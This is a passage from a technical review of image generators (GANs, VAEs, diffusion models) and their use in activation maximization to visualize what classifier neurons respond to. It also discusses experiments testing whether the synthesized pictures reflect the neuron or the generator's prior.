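$$\lambda_{\text{img}}\,\lVert G(z) - x\rVert^2 \;+\; \lambda_{\text{feat}}\,\lVert C(G(z)) - C(x)\rVert^2 \;-\; \lambda_{\text{adv}}\log D(G(z))$$

where the three values of $\lambda$ set the balance. The first loss compares pixels. The second compares features: the comparator, in the main version AlexNet up to its fifth convolutional layer, processes both images, and the loss is the difference between its activations. These activations change little when a texture shifts slightly but a lot when it turns into blur. The third loss rewards realism, and it is the GAN objective in its repaired form, with a discriminator that learns alongside the generator.

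Removing the losses one at a time showed what each contributes:

- With the pixel loss alone, the pictures were blurred.
- With the pixel and realism losses, they were sharp but did not show the objects in the photograph, since any natural-looking picture that roughly fits the blur satisfies both.
- With the pixel and feature losses, they were very noisy. Many unnatural images produce the same features as a photograph, for the same reason that a search on raw pixels can end in noise.
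- With the feature and realism losses, they were good apart from defects at the borders, but training was less stable.

Dosovitskiy and Brox also measured the errors, on a scale where 100% is the average difference between two randomly chosen test images. For codes from fc6, the generator trained on pixels alone had an error of 46% in pixels and 79% in features. With all three losses, the pictures looked better and the feature error fell to 48%, but the pixel error rose to 55%. The generator could recover much of the colour and rough position of large objects even from the classifier's final layer, which has one unit per category.

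Nguyen and colleagues call this kind of network close to a generative model but not a true one, because there is no natural way to draw a new code for it. A Progressive GAN trains on codes drawn from a normal distribution, so a new draw from that distribution gives a picture of the kind it learned to make. The reconstructing generator, by contrast, trained on codes computed from photographs. Each code has 4,096 numbers, which are never negative and vary together in ways that nobody has described. Numbers chosen at random would nearly always form a combination that no photograph produces, and the training does not determine what the generator draws from such a combination. Only codes made by encoding an existing photograph are certain to be suitable.

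A variational autoencoder avoids this problem, and Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained one. Its encoder outputs a mean and a spread for each number in the code, and the generator receives a random draw from the resulting distribution. An added loss pulls these distributions towards a standard normal distribution, so after training one can draw codes directly from the standard normal. Dosovitskiy and Brox did not use this method for the generators that reconstruct pictures from fc6, which also give exactly one picture for each code. Adding random numbers to the input would not by itself produce variety, because each code in the training data is paired with only one photograph and no loss rewards generating a different picture from the same code.

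A search for a neuron's preferred image adjusts a code step by step, so it does not need random sampling. But these adjustments can easily move the code outside the region of codes that photographs produce, so the search needs some limit on which codes it can reach.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in many small steps. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020) showed in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* that such a model could make high-quality pictures. At 256 by 256 pixels, its pictures were about as good as those of a Progressive GAN.

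Training depends on a process that destroys images. Let $x_0$ be a photograph with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;n_t$$

Here $n_t$ is a fresh set of random numbers from a standard normal distribution, one for each colour value. The schedule $\beta_t$ sets the amount of noise and is not learned. In Ho and colleagues' experiments it rises evenly from 0.0001 at step 1 to 0.02 at step 1,000. Because sums of normal noise are again normal noise, one can jump straight to any step:

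$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\;x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;n, \qquad \bar\alpha_t = (1-\beta_1)(1-\beta_2)\cdots(1-\beta_t)$$

With this schedule, the photograph has a weight of about 0.28 at step 500, compared with 0.96 for the noise. At step 1,000, the photograph's weight is about 0.006, so almost nothing of it remains.

For each training example, the program takes a photograph, picks a step $t$ at random, mixes in the right amount of noise and gives the result to a network together with $t$. The network predicts the noise, and the loss is the squared difference between its prediction $\hat n(x_t, t)$ and the noise that the program added:

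$$\lVert n - \hat n(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

There is no second network to outwit, so the training avoids the instability of a GAN.

To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise as $x_{1000}$ and works backwards. At each step the network predicts the noise in the current image, and the program subtracts a small part of the prediction, rescales the result and adds a little fresh noise:

$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\;\hat n(x_t,t)\right) + \sqrt{\beta_t}\;n$$

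The last step adds no fresh noise. Removing all the noise at once would produce a blurry image, as a pixel loss does, because many photographs are compatible with a heavily noisy image and the prediction with the smallest squared error is an average of them. Removing the noise in small steps lets the picture gradually settle on one of them.

A unit in a diffusion model is harder to describe than a unit in a GAN because the same network, with the same weights, runs at every denoising step. The unit therefore produces up to 1,000 feature maps per picture instead of one, the first computed from almost pure noise and the last from a nearly finished image. The code is also larger. The starting noise has as many numbers as the picture itself, which is 196,608 for a colour image 256 pixels square, while a Progressive GAN's code has 512. The noise added along the way also affects the result.

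Running a large network hundreds of times is slow. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, cite an earlier model that worked on pixels and needed about five days on one high-end processor to make 50,000 pictures, or roughly nine seconds each. Much of that computation goes into detail that people can't see, so they ran the diffusion process in a compressed space, called the latent space.

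An encoder first reduces the photograph to a smaller grid. If it reduces width and height by a factor of 8, a 512-by-512-pixel image becomes a 64-by-64 grid with several numbers at each position. The diffusion network learns to remove noise added to this grid. To generate an image, the network produces a clean grid, and a decoder turns it into pixels in one pass. Rombach and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder beforehand, with a loss on the features of another network and an adversarial loss, much as Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained their generator. So the realism of the finest detail still comes partly from adversarial training.

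They also made the picture depend on a written prompt as well as on the noise. A separate network turns the words into lists of numbers. At several layers of the diffusion network, an operation called cross-attention takes a weighted average of these lists for each position in the image grid, with more weight on the words that match what is at that position.

### Which generators are in use

Diffusion models have taken the place GANs held in the late 2010s, alongside autoregressive models, which generate an image piece by piece, each piece depending on the ones before. Most of the earlier work cited in *Native-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2025) uses one of these two kinds of model. Many of the newer diffusion models it cites remove the noise with a transformer, where Ho and colleagues used a convolutional network. One paper's citations are only rough evidence of what the field uses. The adversarial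 losses used in GANs still help to train parts of diffusion systems, including some of the methods for generating a picture in fewer steps.

Studies of single neurons have been slow to adopt newer generators, and much of the best-known evidence comes from older ones. Nguyen and colleagues searched the codes of the Dosovitskiy–Brox generator, and Bau and colleagues examined units in Progressive GANs. Diffusion models appear mainly in more recent work. The older networks are still useful for this purpose because they turn a short code into a picture in a single pass, so one backward pass is enough to calculate how every number in the code affects a neuron that receives the picture. With a diffusion model, the same calculation has to go back through every generation step or use an approximation.

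## Searching a generator for the picture a neuron responds to most

Nguyen and colleagues named their 2016 method deep generator network activation maximization, or DGN-AM. In most of their experiments, they used a generator that Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained to reconstruct photographs from a classifier's fc6 activations. The generator's input code has 4,096 numbers, about 38 times fewer than the values in an input image for CaffeNet. The search can only find images that the generator can produce.

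### The algorithm

DGN-AM uses two trained networks, the generator and the network under study, and leaves the weights of both fixed. Only the code changes. A search for one unit's preferred image goes as follows:

1. Start from a random code.
2. Run the code through the generator to get a picture.
3. Feed the picture to the network under study and read the unit's activation.
4. Run a backward pass from the unit to the picture, and on through the generator to the code.
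5. Change each number in the code slightly in the direction that raises the activation. If a number leaves its permitted range, move it back to the nearest limit.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then draw the picture for the final code.

Step 4 is an application of the chain rule. Write $z_i$ for one number in the code, $x_p$ for one pixel value in the picture $G(z)$, and $a$ for the unit's activation. Then

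$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial z_i} = \sum_p \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_p}\,\frac{\partial x_p}{\partial z_i}$$

The first factor is the same pixel gradient that produces noise in a search on raw pixels. The second is how much the pixel changes when $z_i$ increases slightly. If part of the pixel gradient is fine noise, unrelated to the effects of small changes in the code, its contributions cancel out in the sum. The generator can act on the remaining part, which usually changes many pixels together.

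Nguyen and colleagues used two limits to keep the code near those that photographs produce. The first is a penalty on the length of the code, so that the objective is

$$z^* = \arg\max_z \left( a(G(z)) - \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert \right), \qquad \lambda = 0.005$$

The second is clipping, which keeps each number in the code between 0 and $3\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the corresponding fc6 unit's activation when the encoder processes ImageNet's validation photographs. The lower limit is 0 because these units never output a negative value. Clipping improved the pictures substantially, though the researchers call it a primitive prior. It treats each number separately, so the search can still reach a combination of permitted values that no photograph would produce.

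Nguyen, Clune and colleagues (2016), in *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, write the penalty as a slight shrinking of the code in every round. With the raw activation as the target and a step size $\epsilon$, the update is

$$z_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,z_t + \epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(G(z_t))}{\partial z_t}$$

followed by clipping. (Strictly, this form corresponds to a penalty on half the squared length.) With $\lambda = 0.005$, each number loses 0.5% of its value per round. A number that the gradient never pushes up or down would lose about 39% in 100 rounds, so features that do nothing for the unit gradually fade from the picture.

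### One update with invented numbers

Suppose a toy generator turns a code of two numbers into a picture of two pixels, with $x_1 = 2z_1 + z_2$ and $x_2 = z_1 + 3z_2$. The unit's activation is $a = 3x_1 - 2x_2$. The code is currently (2, 0.2), the step size is 0.1, and both numbers in the code must stay between 0 and 3. These values are invented, but $\lambda = 0.005$ comes from the real method.

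The generator outputs the picture (4.2, 2.6), and the activation is 3 × 4.2 − 2 × 2.6 = 7.4. The backward pass first computes the activation's derivatives with respect to the two pixels, which are 3 and −2. It then combines them with the generator's weights. The derivative is 3 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 4 for $z_1$ and 3 × 1 − 2 × 3 = −3 for $z_2$.

Shrinking the code by 0.5% gives (1.99, 0.199). Adding 0.1 times the derivatives gives (2.39, −0.101). The second number is below its lower limit, so clipping sets it to 0, and the new code is (2.39, 0). The generator turns this code into the picture (4.78, 2.39), and the activation rises to 9.56.

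Without clipping, the activation would have reached 9.86. Clipping lowers the activation but keeps the code near those that photographs produce. In real networks, the derivatives change as the code changes, so the program has to recalculate them in every round.

### Settings chosen by eye

Nguyen and colleagues tried random combinations of the penalty weight, the number of rounds and the step size, and kept the settings that gave the best-looking pictures. They could not have chosen by activation, because they found no correlation between how strongly a picture activates a unit and how recognizable it is. The pictures therefore reflect people's preference for recognizable images as well as the unit's response.

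In *Plug & Play Generative Networks*, Nguyen and colleagues reproduced DGN-AM and confirmed that it works, but their pictures looked slightly worse when they ran a long search with a constant step size instead of the original few rounds with a shrinking step size. They also confirmed that searches from different starting codes tend to end in much the same picture.

### Why the code comes from a fully connected layer

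Dosovitskiy and Brox had trained separate generators for different layers of the encoder, and Nguyen and colleagues compared four of them. Codes from the third and fifth layers, both convolutional, typically gave pictures full of repeated fragments. Codes from the fully connected layers fc6 and fc7 gave much more coherent objects, and fc6 gave the best pictures.

This was surprising because generators for the lower layers reconstruct photographs much better, since those layers record more of the details. But a code computed from a photograph already contains a consistent arrangement of details, which a search has to create from scratch.

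Nguyen and colleagues suggest that this is harder with a convolutional code because each number describes only a small area. A search for a picture of a robin must adjust the numbers for every area separately, and nothing in the code fixes whether the picture contains one robin or four. The result can be several scattered pieces, as with a search on raw pixels. In fc6, each unit takes input from the whole image, and the layer's numbers carry information about how many objects there are, where they are and how large. Changing one of these numbers can alter the entire picture in a coordinated way.

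They also suggest that convolutional codes may be harder to search because they contain more numbers, which is compatible with the first explanation. The fifth layer holds 43,264 values before pooling, about ten times as many as fc6. The comparison doesn't separate the two explanations, because the fully connected codes are both smaller and more global.

The choice of layer seems to affect how the picture looks more than how strongly it activates the neuron. Xiao and Kreiman (2019), in *Gradient-Free Activation Maximization for Identifying Effective Stimuli*, used a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary search, to optimize the codes for all eight Dosovitskiy–Brox generators. Most generators for the fourth layer and above reached similarly high activations, although the one for the final layer did somewhat worse. For units in the second layer of CaffeNet, almost any generator worked, and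 so did a search on raw pixels. These units respond to small, simple patterns, so the arrangement of the whole picture hardly matters.

### Pictures for output and hidden units

For many of CaffeNet's output units, DGN-AM produced a single, complete object with natural colours, such as a table lamp with its base and shade. In a comparison with seven earlier methods, Nguyen and colleagues judged their own pictures the most realistic. They acknowledged that this judgement is subjective, but they took the categories from earlier papers instead of choosing their best results, and they also printed 120 random pictures. Some of the random ones are less impressive, and pictures for dog breeds often show blobs of fur texture without a whole dog.

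The earlier pictures left open whether classifiers learn the overall shape of an object, and the complete objects in these images could help answer that. If the shape comes from the classifier, then even its final layer must depend on a good deal of global structure. But the shape could come from the generator instead, a possibility the researchers tested separately.

Hidden units were a harder test because many respond to small patterns or parts of objects, whereas the generator learned to produce entire photographs. Earlier methods had also produced strange, hard-to-interpret pictures for hidden units in the fully connected layers. Nguyen and colleagues synthesized pictures for units in all eight layers of a CaffeNet network and compared them with pictures of the same units from *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, which used hand-made priors and started from averages of real photographs.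 The two methods often agreed on what a unit responds to, but DGN-AM gave more realistic colours and textures without needing the averages. In fc6 and fc7, both methods' pictures seemed to blend different objects, so the blending is probably not peculiar to this generator.

The main exception was units in the fourth, fifth and sixth layers that respond to human or animal faces. DGN-AM produced poor pictures for these units, and the older method did better. The paper doesn't explain why. The generator's training probably isn't the whole cause, because *Plug & Play Generative Networks* later obtained many kinds of human and dog faces for a face unit. Its generator was trained with the same three losses, but its search used a better prior on the code.

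### Comparing the pictures with people's labels

Nguyen and colleagues also compared their pictures for a scene classifier's hidden units with the labels people had given those units in the study by Zhou and colleagues. They used the same generator as before, although it had been trained on ImageNet photographs and the classifier on images of scenes.

For a sample of fifth-layer units, the researchers placed five generated pictures beside five photographs with the important region highlighted. The generated pictures fitted the labels, such as "lighthouse". Other pictures suggested units for water towers and fountains. This is encouraging because DGN-AM recovered the labels without searching through a collection of photographs. However, the researchers judged the fit themselves, and the paper describes no test in which people named the generated pictures without knowing the labels.

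People had labelled unit 106 as a detector of television screens, but the generated pictures showed screens with people on them. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that the unit also responds to people on television. The pictures don't show whether a person without a screen would activate the unit, or whether a person merely adds to the effect of the screen. Testing the unit on separate photographs of people and screens would help to decide.

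In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues describe searching for images that would make a captioning network output the sentence "A bird is sitting on a branch." The generated pictures contained branches or trees but no birds, which suggested that the network didn't need a bird to produce the caption. To test this, the researchers took a real photograph of a bird on a branch, which the network captioned correctly, and removed the bird with Photoshop. The network still reported a bird. It had evidently learned to associate birds with branches so strongly that a branch was enough.

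### A video classifier that ignores the order of frames

DGN-AM can also synthesize a video, using a series of codes instead of a single code. Nguyen and colleagues applied it to LRCN, a network trained on 13,320 videos to classify videos into 101 human activities. In LRCN, a convolutional network extracts features from each frame, and a recurrent network combines them by processing the sequence one frame at a time.

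The researchers synthesized a video of 160 frames for each output unit. For an activity such as basketball, the frames looked like separate moments from a game, with no smooth movement between them. This suggested that the order of frames had little effect on the network's decisions. They tested this by shuffling the frames of real videos, and the decisions hardly changed.

LRCN includes a recurrent network so that it can use the order of frames, but it doesn't use that order, and its accuracy score would not have shown this. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that its developers could retrain it to learn the correct sequence.

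### Watching a unit change during training

Pictures synthesized for the same unit at different points in training can show how its response develops. Nguyen and colleagues trained a CaffeNet classifier, saved a copy after every 10,000 updates and synthesized pictures for each copy. Early pictures for the "swimming trunks" output showed people against a blue ocean. At around 300,000 updates, the pictures showed the trunks themselves. The network apparently relied on the setting before it learned the object, since most photographs of swimming trunks presumably include water. Nguyen and colleagues also report in their survey that units in the lower layers tend to settle sooner than those in the higher layers.

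Over the first 200,000 updates, the pictures became clearer as the classifier became more accurate. To find out whether overfitting also affects them, the researchers trained two more networks on only part of ImageNet. Both memorized their training photographs but did badly on new ones:

| Share of ImageNet used in training | Accuracy on training photographs | Accuracy on new photographs |
|---|---|---|
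| 10% | 100% | 20.2% |
| 25% | 100% | 31.5% |
| 100% | 79.5% | 57.4% |

The pictures for the two overfitted networks were recognizable but worse than those for the third network, so the quality of a network's pictures is some indication of how well it handles new photographs. It is a poor guide to the network's accuracy on individual categories. Output units for the categories with the lowest accuracy gave pictures as good as the rest, probably because the network confuses pairs such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which look the same in any picture.

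### Driving two units together

A search can also aim to raise two activations, $a_1$ and $a_2$. Simply adding them often fails because one unit is easier to activate. If the "bell pepper" unit responds more readily than the "candle" unit, the search produces a bell pepper and no candle. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty for the difference between the two:

$$a_1(G(z)) + a_2(G(z)) - \lambda\,\lVert z\rVert - \gamma\,\lvert a_1(G(z)) - a_2(G(z))\rvert$$

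Suppose one picture gives activations of 60 and 0, and another gives 25 and 25. By the plain sum, the first picture scores higher, 60 to 50. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the first picture loses 30 points for the imbalance and the second loses none, so the second scores higher, 50 to 30 (ignoring the penalty on the code).

The results varied with the pair of units. "Goldfish" and "brambling", a small bird, gave a red brambling. "Dining table" and "brambling" gave a brambling sitting on a table. Some pairs gave a kind of image that searching with a single unit had not found. "American lobster" and "candles" gave people eating a lobster from a plate, and "prison" and "candles" gave the outside of a prison at night. The lobster picture suggests that the lobster unit responds to lobster as food as well as to the live animal, although the picture depends on both units and doesn't isolate the contribution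 of either.

Sometimes a second unit becomes active when nobody wants it to. The antelopes hartebeest and impala look alike, and a picture that strongly activates the "hartebeest" unit usually activates the "impala" unit too, occasionally even more strongly. In these cases a preferred image doesn't show what is special about the unit. One remedy is to raise one activation while lowering the other. Another is to maximize the logarithm of the unit's softmax value, which compares its activation with those of all $n$ units in the layer:

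$$\log s_i = a_i - \log\left(e^{a_1} + e^{a_2} + \dots + e^{a_n}\right)$$

The softmax output for unit $i$ rises when that unit's activation increases relative to the others, and stays the same when all the activations increase by the same amount. In a preliminary test, maximizing the softmax output produced different patterns for Indian and African elephants, whose ordinary generated pictures were almost indistinguishable. The researchers could not yet fully interpret those patterns. The photographs that most activated the two elephant units were also almost indistinguishable, so the similarity did not come from the generator alone.

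### Networks unlike the encoder

The generator was trained on codes from a CaffeNet encoder, and it produced the best pictures when the network under study had the same architecture. When the architectures matched, training the studied network on different data did little harm to the pictures. For the scene classifier's output units, the generator produced convincing ballrooms, jail cells and picnic areas, none of which are ImageNet categories.

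Pictures for the video classifier were less sharp. Nguyen and colleagues could not tell whether this was because its architecture is a heavily modified version of CaffeNet or because its training videos show people doing things, whereas ImageNet's photographs mostly centre on objects. To examine architecture separately, they used two other classifiers trained on ImageNet. GoogLeNet has 22 layers, and its five highest-scoring categories include the right one for 88.9% of photographs. ResNet-50 has 50 layers, with connections that skip some of them, and its top five include the right category for 93.3%. The pictures were worse for GoogLeNet than for CaffeNet, and worst for ResNet-50, the network least like the encoder.

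ResNet-50 is also the deepest of the three, so depth is another possible explanation. The gradient may become less useful as it passes back through every layer to the picture. Since dissimilarity and depth increased together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Xiao and Kreiman provide some evidence that the generator has enough range. They used the fc6 generator to study CaffeNet, two ResNets with 152 and 269 layers, three networks from the Inception family (which grew out of GoogLeNet), and a scene classifier. From each network they took 100 units in each of four layers. For the great majority of these units, their search found a picture that gave a higher activation than any of more than 1.4 million ImageNet photographs. So a generator built around CaffeNet can produce very effective images for networks with different designs. The images can still be hard to interpret. The picture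 for CaffeNet's own "loudspeaker" unit had features reminiscent of loudspeakers but did not show a realistic one.

Training a new generator for each network might give clearer pictures, but Nguyen and colleagues thought it would take too much computation to do routinely. Zhang and colleagues do train a new generator in *An Adversarial Framework for Generating Unseen Images by Activation Maximization*. Their method, ProbeGAN, maximizes activation as part of the generator's training instead of in a search afterward. They designed it for categories missing from the available images, and report that it produces much better pictures of those categories than the methods they compared it with.

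The dependence on architecture makes it risky to compare networks by their preferred images. If ResNet-50's picture of a candle is less clear than CaffeNet's, the generator may suit CaffeNet better. The search settings can also differ, because each architecture often needs its own to give good pictures, as Nguyen and colleagues note in their survey.

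## Whether the picture reflects the neuron or the generator

The generator in DGN-AM learned from photographs, so its pictures tend to look like photographs no matter which unit they are meant to activate. A lifelike picture of a table lamp could mean that the unit responds to a whole lamp, or that it responds only to the shade and the generator added the base because the two appear together in its training photographs. Nguyen and colleagues examined this problem in 2016 by training classifiers for which they knew roughly what a correct picture would look like.

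### How a prior can outweigh the unit

Montavon, Samek and Müller (2017), in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks*, write a search with a prior as maximizing a sum:

$$\log p(y|x) + \log p(x)$$

The first term comes from the classifier and the second from the prior. By Bayes' rule, the sum equals $\log p(x|y)$ apart from a constant and the errors of the two models, so the search looks for the most probable image of that category.

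Suppose the classifier gives one image a probability of 0.99 and another 0.90, while the prior gives the second image ten times the probability of the first. The first image scores higher on the classifier's term by log(0.99/0.90), or about 0.1, but lower on the prior's term by log 10, or about 2.3, so the second image's total is higher by about 2.2. If a prior fits some set of photographs too closely, its term almost entirely determines which image scores highest.

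Montavon and colleagues warn that such a prior can hide a classifier's failures. They consider a slightly weak prior, such as one that only favours natural colours, good enough for checking a classifier. A weak prior is a bigger problem when the classifier already handles a category correctly and the aim is to see what it has learned, because the picture may be far from any real example.

They also searched for pictures of handwritten digits using three different priors: a penalty for straying from the average image of the digit, a learned model of digit images, and a generator. The classifier recognized all the resulting pictures with full certainty, but only the learned model and the generator gave sharp, realistic digits, so the sharpness came from the prior.

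### Classifiers trained on altered photographs

For the 2016 test, Nguyen and colleagues trained three networks with CaffeNet's architecture, each on 2,000 categories. Half were the ordinary ImageNet categories and half contained altered ImageNet photographs. Each network had its own alteration:

- Shuffled quarters: the researchers cut each photograph into four and put the pieces back in random order, which breaks up the overall shape but keeps the textures.
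- Swapped colours: they exchanged the colour channels, so that green grass appears blue and a blue sky appears red.
- Blur: they smoothed away the fine detail.

They then searched for preferred images with the same generator, without retraining it. The units for altered categories gave cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while the units for ordinary categories often gave coherent objects with natural colours and sharp textures. If the generator alone determined how the pictures looked, both groups would have given ordinary-looking pictures. Since the two groups shared a network and a generator, the difference must come from what the units had learned.

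Surprisingly, a generator trained on ordinary photographs can draw a cut-up bird. The loose limits on the code probably help, since they permit codes that no photograph produces. A stricter prior might give more realistic pictures but exclude the cut-up bird. In their 2019 survey, Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful prior is more likely to produce misleading pictures.

The survey also suggests using the colour result to detect programming errors. If an error swapped the colour channels before images reached a classifier, the accuracy score might not reveal it, but the preferred images would have the wrong colours.

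Nguyen and colleagues cite these experiments as evidence that the complete objects in CaffeNet's pictures come from the classifier. The experiments support this only partly, because the training made the altered properties unusually important for classification. A network that must tell ordinary birds from cut-up birds has to learn whether the bird is in one piece. CaffeNet has no category for cut-up birds, so its "brambling" unit could be largely insensitive to overall shape with little loss of accuracy. The experiments show that the generator doesn't override a property that strongly affects the unit's activation, but they leave open the possibility that it fills in whatever is usual in photographs when a property has no effect on the activation.

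### How much the activation leaves open

More recent experiments show how much a picture can change while the activation stays about the same. In *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to make pictures that activate chosen features of DINOv3. They obtained these features from a variant of the sparse autoencoder, an added network that represents a layer's activations using many features, only a few of which are active at once.

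One test added a second goal to the search, matching a written description of a great white shark. Across four pictures, the match score rose from 4.2 to 40.8 and the content changed completely, yet the feature's activation stayed between 16.1 and 17.7. When the second goal was to resemble a reference image, the search increasingly reproduced that image, again at roughly the same activation. These results show that a high activation alone may leave most of a picture's content undetermined, although a generator influences the search less directly than a prompt does.

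Zhou and colleagues also replaced their diffusion model, trained on ImageNet, with one trained on 70,000 pictures of faces. One automatic score for image quality fell from 0.58 to 0.48, while another barely changed. They conclude that the pictures must be interpreted relative to the chosen prior. However, both scores measure how good a picture looks, so they can't show how often the face model would mislead someone about a feature.

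The feature still has a large effect, and the pictures resemble the diffusion model's ordinary output less as the search pushes the activation higher. For one feature, the researchers compared sets of 2,000 generated pictures with ordinary output. On a standard measure, the distance between the two sets was 30 at an average activation of 6.2 and 65 at an average of 16.2, compared with 0.3 between two sets of ordinary output.

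### Typical and untypical views

Some DGN-AM pictures show patches of dog fur without a dog, or a school bus cut off at the side of the image. To find out whether the generator caused this, Nguyen and colleagues chose five categories whose pictures showed no typical view: school bus, cup, Irish terrier, tabby cat and hartebeest. For each category, they moved all the typical photographs into a new, separate category. They then added modified copies of photographs until each of these ten categories had about 1,300 images, like the rest of the dataset, and trained a new network on all 1,005 categories.

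The units for the new categories gave typical views, including a whole school bus with wheels and windows and an Irish terrier standing on its feet. The units for the remaining photographs gave pictures similar to the earlier, atypical ones. The generator can therefore draw a whole school bus, so its limits can't explain why the original unit's pictures lacked one.

The researchers' explanation is that the original categories contain many different views and few typical ones. They compared the share of typical photographs in these categories with the share in five categories whose pictures often do show a typical view:

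| Pictures lacked a typical view | Typical photographs | Pictures often showed a typical view | Typical photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus | 2% | Joystick | 19% |
| Tabby cat | 3% | Lipstick | 29% |
| Irish terrier | 4% | Table lamp | 31% |
| Hartebeest | 6% | Beacon | 39% |
| Cup | 18% | Brambling | 49% |

The average is 6.6% on the left and 33.4% on the right. This fits the explanation, though cup and joystick have almost the same share and fall on opposite sides. The new categories were also unusually uniform. Two per cent of 1,300 is 26, so the new school bus category contained roughly 50 versions of each original photograph. A unit trained on so little variety should be easy to visualize. The search may do worse with a varied category partly because it must produce a single picture, which would be a limitation of the method rather than a property of the unit.

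### Looking for memorized photographs

A generator could also produce realistic pictures by reproducing its training photographs. Searching over its codes would then amount to picking photographs from a collection, with the same drawbacks.

To test whether the generator had memorized training photographs, Nguyen and colleagues took a sample of generated pictures and looked for the most similar training photograph in the same category as each one. They compared both pixels and activations in each of CaffeNet's eight layers. The deeper layers matter because a copy shifted by a few pixels can have very different pixel values from the original, as in Dosovitskiy and Brox's example of the stripes. They found no evidence of memorized photographs.

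This makes wholesale copying unlikely, but the search could miss a copy of a photograph from a different category, or a picture assembled from parts of several photographs. The result also doesn't apply to other generators. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (Bohacek, Fel and colleagues, 2025) reports cases where popular diffusion models reproduce very specific visual templates from their training data.

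### Activation and recognizability

Nguyen and colleagues report no correlation between how strongly a picture activates a unit and how recognizable the picture is, although they don't explain how they rated recognizability. The clarity of a picture of a candle, for example, therefore doesn't indicate how strongly the unit responds to it.

When two search settings give similar activations, researchers who choose between them by eye favour the one that lets the generator produce more natural pictures. Because realism helped decide the setting, it can't also count as evidence about the unit.

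### Hidden units and background objects

The altered-class and typical-view experiments concern output units, whose correct pictures are known from the training labels, but hidden units have no such labels. For some hidden units, the researchers could compare the pictures with descriptions people had written from photographs, but they had no independent way to tell which parts of a picture came from the generator. The poor pictures for hidden face units suggest that the generator, or the limits on its code, can keep a picture from showing what a unit responds to.

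The researchers also judged the results by eye. This is probably good enough for obvious differences such as swapped colours, but less reliable for deciding whether a picture shows one coherent animal or a convincing arrangement of fragments.

The controls also do not show whether the "lawn mower" unit responds to grass. They changed the shape, colour or sharpness of whole photographs without separating objects from their usual backgrounds. The generator had seen mowers on grass in ImageNet, so the grass in the picture could come from the generator or from the network that contains the unit. An edited photograph would be better evidence, as when Nguyen and colleagues removed a bird from its branch and the captioning network still reported a bird. For the mower, researchers could replace the lawn with a concrete floor and measure how far the activation falls.

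### Objects that a generator can't draw

A generator's range is the set of all pictures it can produce from some code. If a unit responds most to something outside that range, the search will return something else, which may still look natural. In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) developed two ways to find what a generator omits.

They began by comparing 10,000 generated pictures with 10,000 photographs of the same kind of scene. A segmentation network labelled every pixel with one of 336 object classes, and they measured the average area that each class covered. A Progressive GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. One trained on bedrooms left out many people, cushions, carpets, lamps and pieces of furniture, and one trained on kitchens produced too few chairs and stove exhausts.

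The researchers also combined these differences into a single distance that accounts for how the areas vary together. For bedrooms, two sets of real photographs were 5.6 apart. Images from StyleGAN, a later design than Progressive GAN, were 22.6 from the photographs, those from Progressive GAN 85.2, and those from an older GAN 428.4. Better generators omit less, but even StyleGAN's images contained too few doors, wardrobes and people.

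These statistics show that a generator rarely draws an object, but not that it cannot. The direct test is to take a photograph containing the object and search for a code that reproduces the photograph. But with a network as deep as a Progressive GAN, this search fails even on images the generator made itself, so a failure on a photograph does not show that the generator cannot draw the object.

Bau and colleagues solved an easier problem. They split the generator $G$ into several early layers and the remaining later layers, $G_f$, and searched for activations to feed into $G_f$ instead of a code:

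1. Train another network to estimate the code behind a picture, building it up one layer at a time.
2. Give it a photograph, and run the estimated code through the early layers to get starting activations.
3. Make small changes to the activations in those layers until the later layers reproduce the photograph as closely as possible.

Every picture that $G$ can make passes through $G_f$, so anything outside the range of $G_f$ is also outside the range of $G$. But $G_f$ may be able to produce pictures that no code leads to, so the test can show that the whole generator is unable to produce a picture, but not that it is able to. The method reconstructed generated pictures almost perfectly, so its failures on photographs are probably due to the generator, though photographs may also be harder for the search.

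When the researchers reconstructed photographs of churches, the generator left out large human figures and filled in the scene as if nobody had been there, rather than drawing them badly or as noise. It omitted the parallel lines of a fence in the same way. The bedroom generator turned a dining table with a white tablecloth into something like a bed with a white sheet. Rarity doesn't fully explain the omissions, since the generator left out people rather than fountains, even though people are more common in the church photographs.

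A search for a neuron's preferred image would be very misleading if the generator substituted a different object for the one the neuron prefers. For example, if a neuron responded to white tablecloths, a search using a generator trained on bedrooms might produce a neat picture of a bed, and nothing in the picture would show that another image would activate the neuron more strongly.

Bau and colleagues studied GANs trained on one kind of scene each, not the Dosovitskiy–Brox generator that DGN-AM uses. That generator probably has fewer such gaps because it was trained on all of ImageNet and had to reconstruct each photograph. Its training penalized every difference from the original, including a missing person, whereas an ordinary GAN never has to reproduce any particular photograph.

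Newer generators have gaps as well. Bohacek and colleagues used four diffusion models to generate images from the captions of real photographs, then compared the contents of the two sets using a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 features, which avoids a fixed list of object names. The models drew some things too rarely, such as bird feeders, DVD discs and the white space on documents, and others too often, such as wooden backgrounds and palm trees. Like the segmentation statistics, this comparison shows what a model tends to draw, not the limits of what it can draw. But a model that adds palm trees unprompted might also add them to a unit's preferred image.

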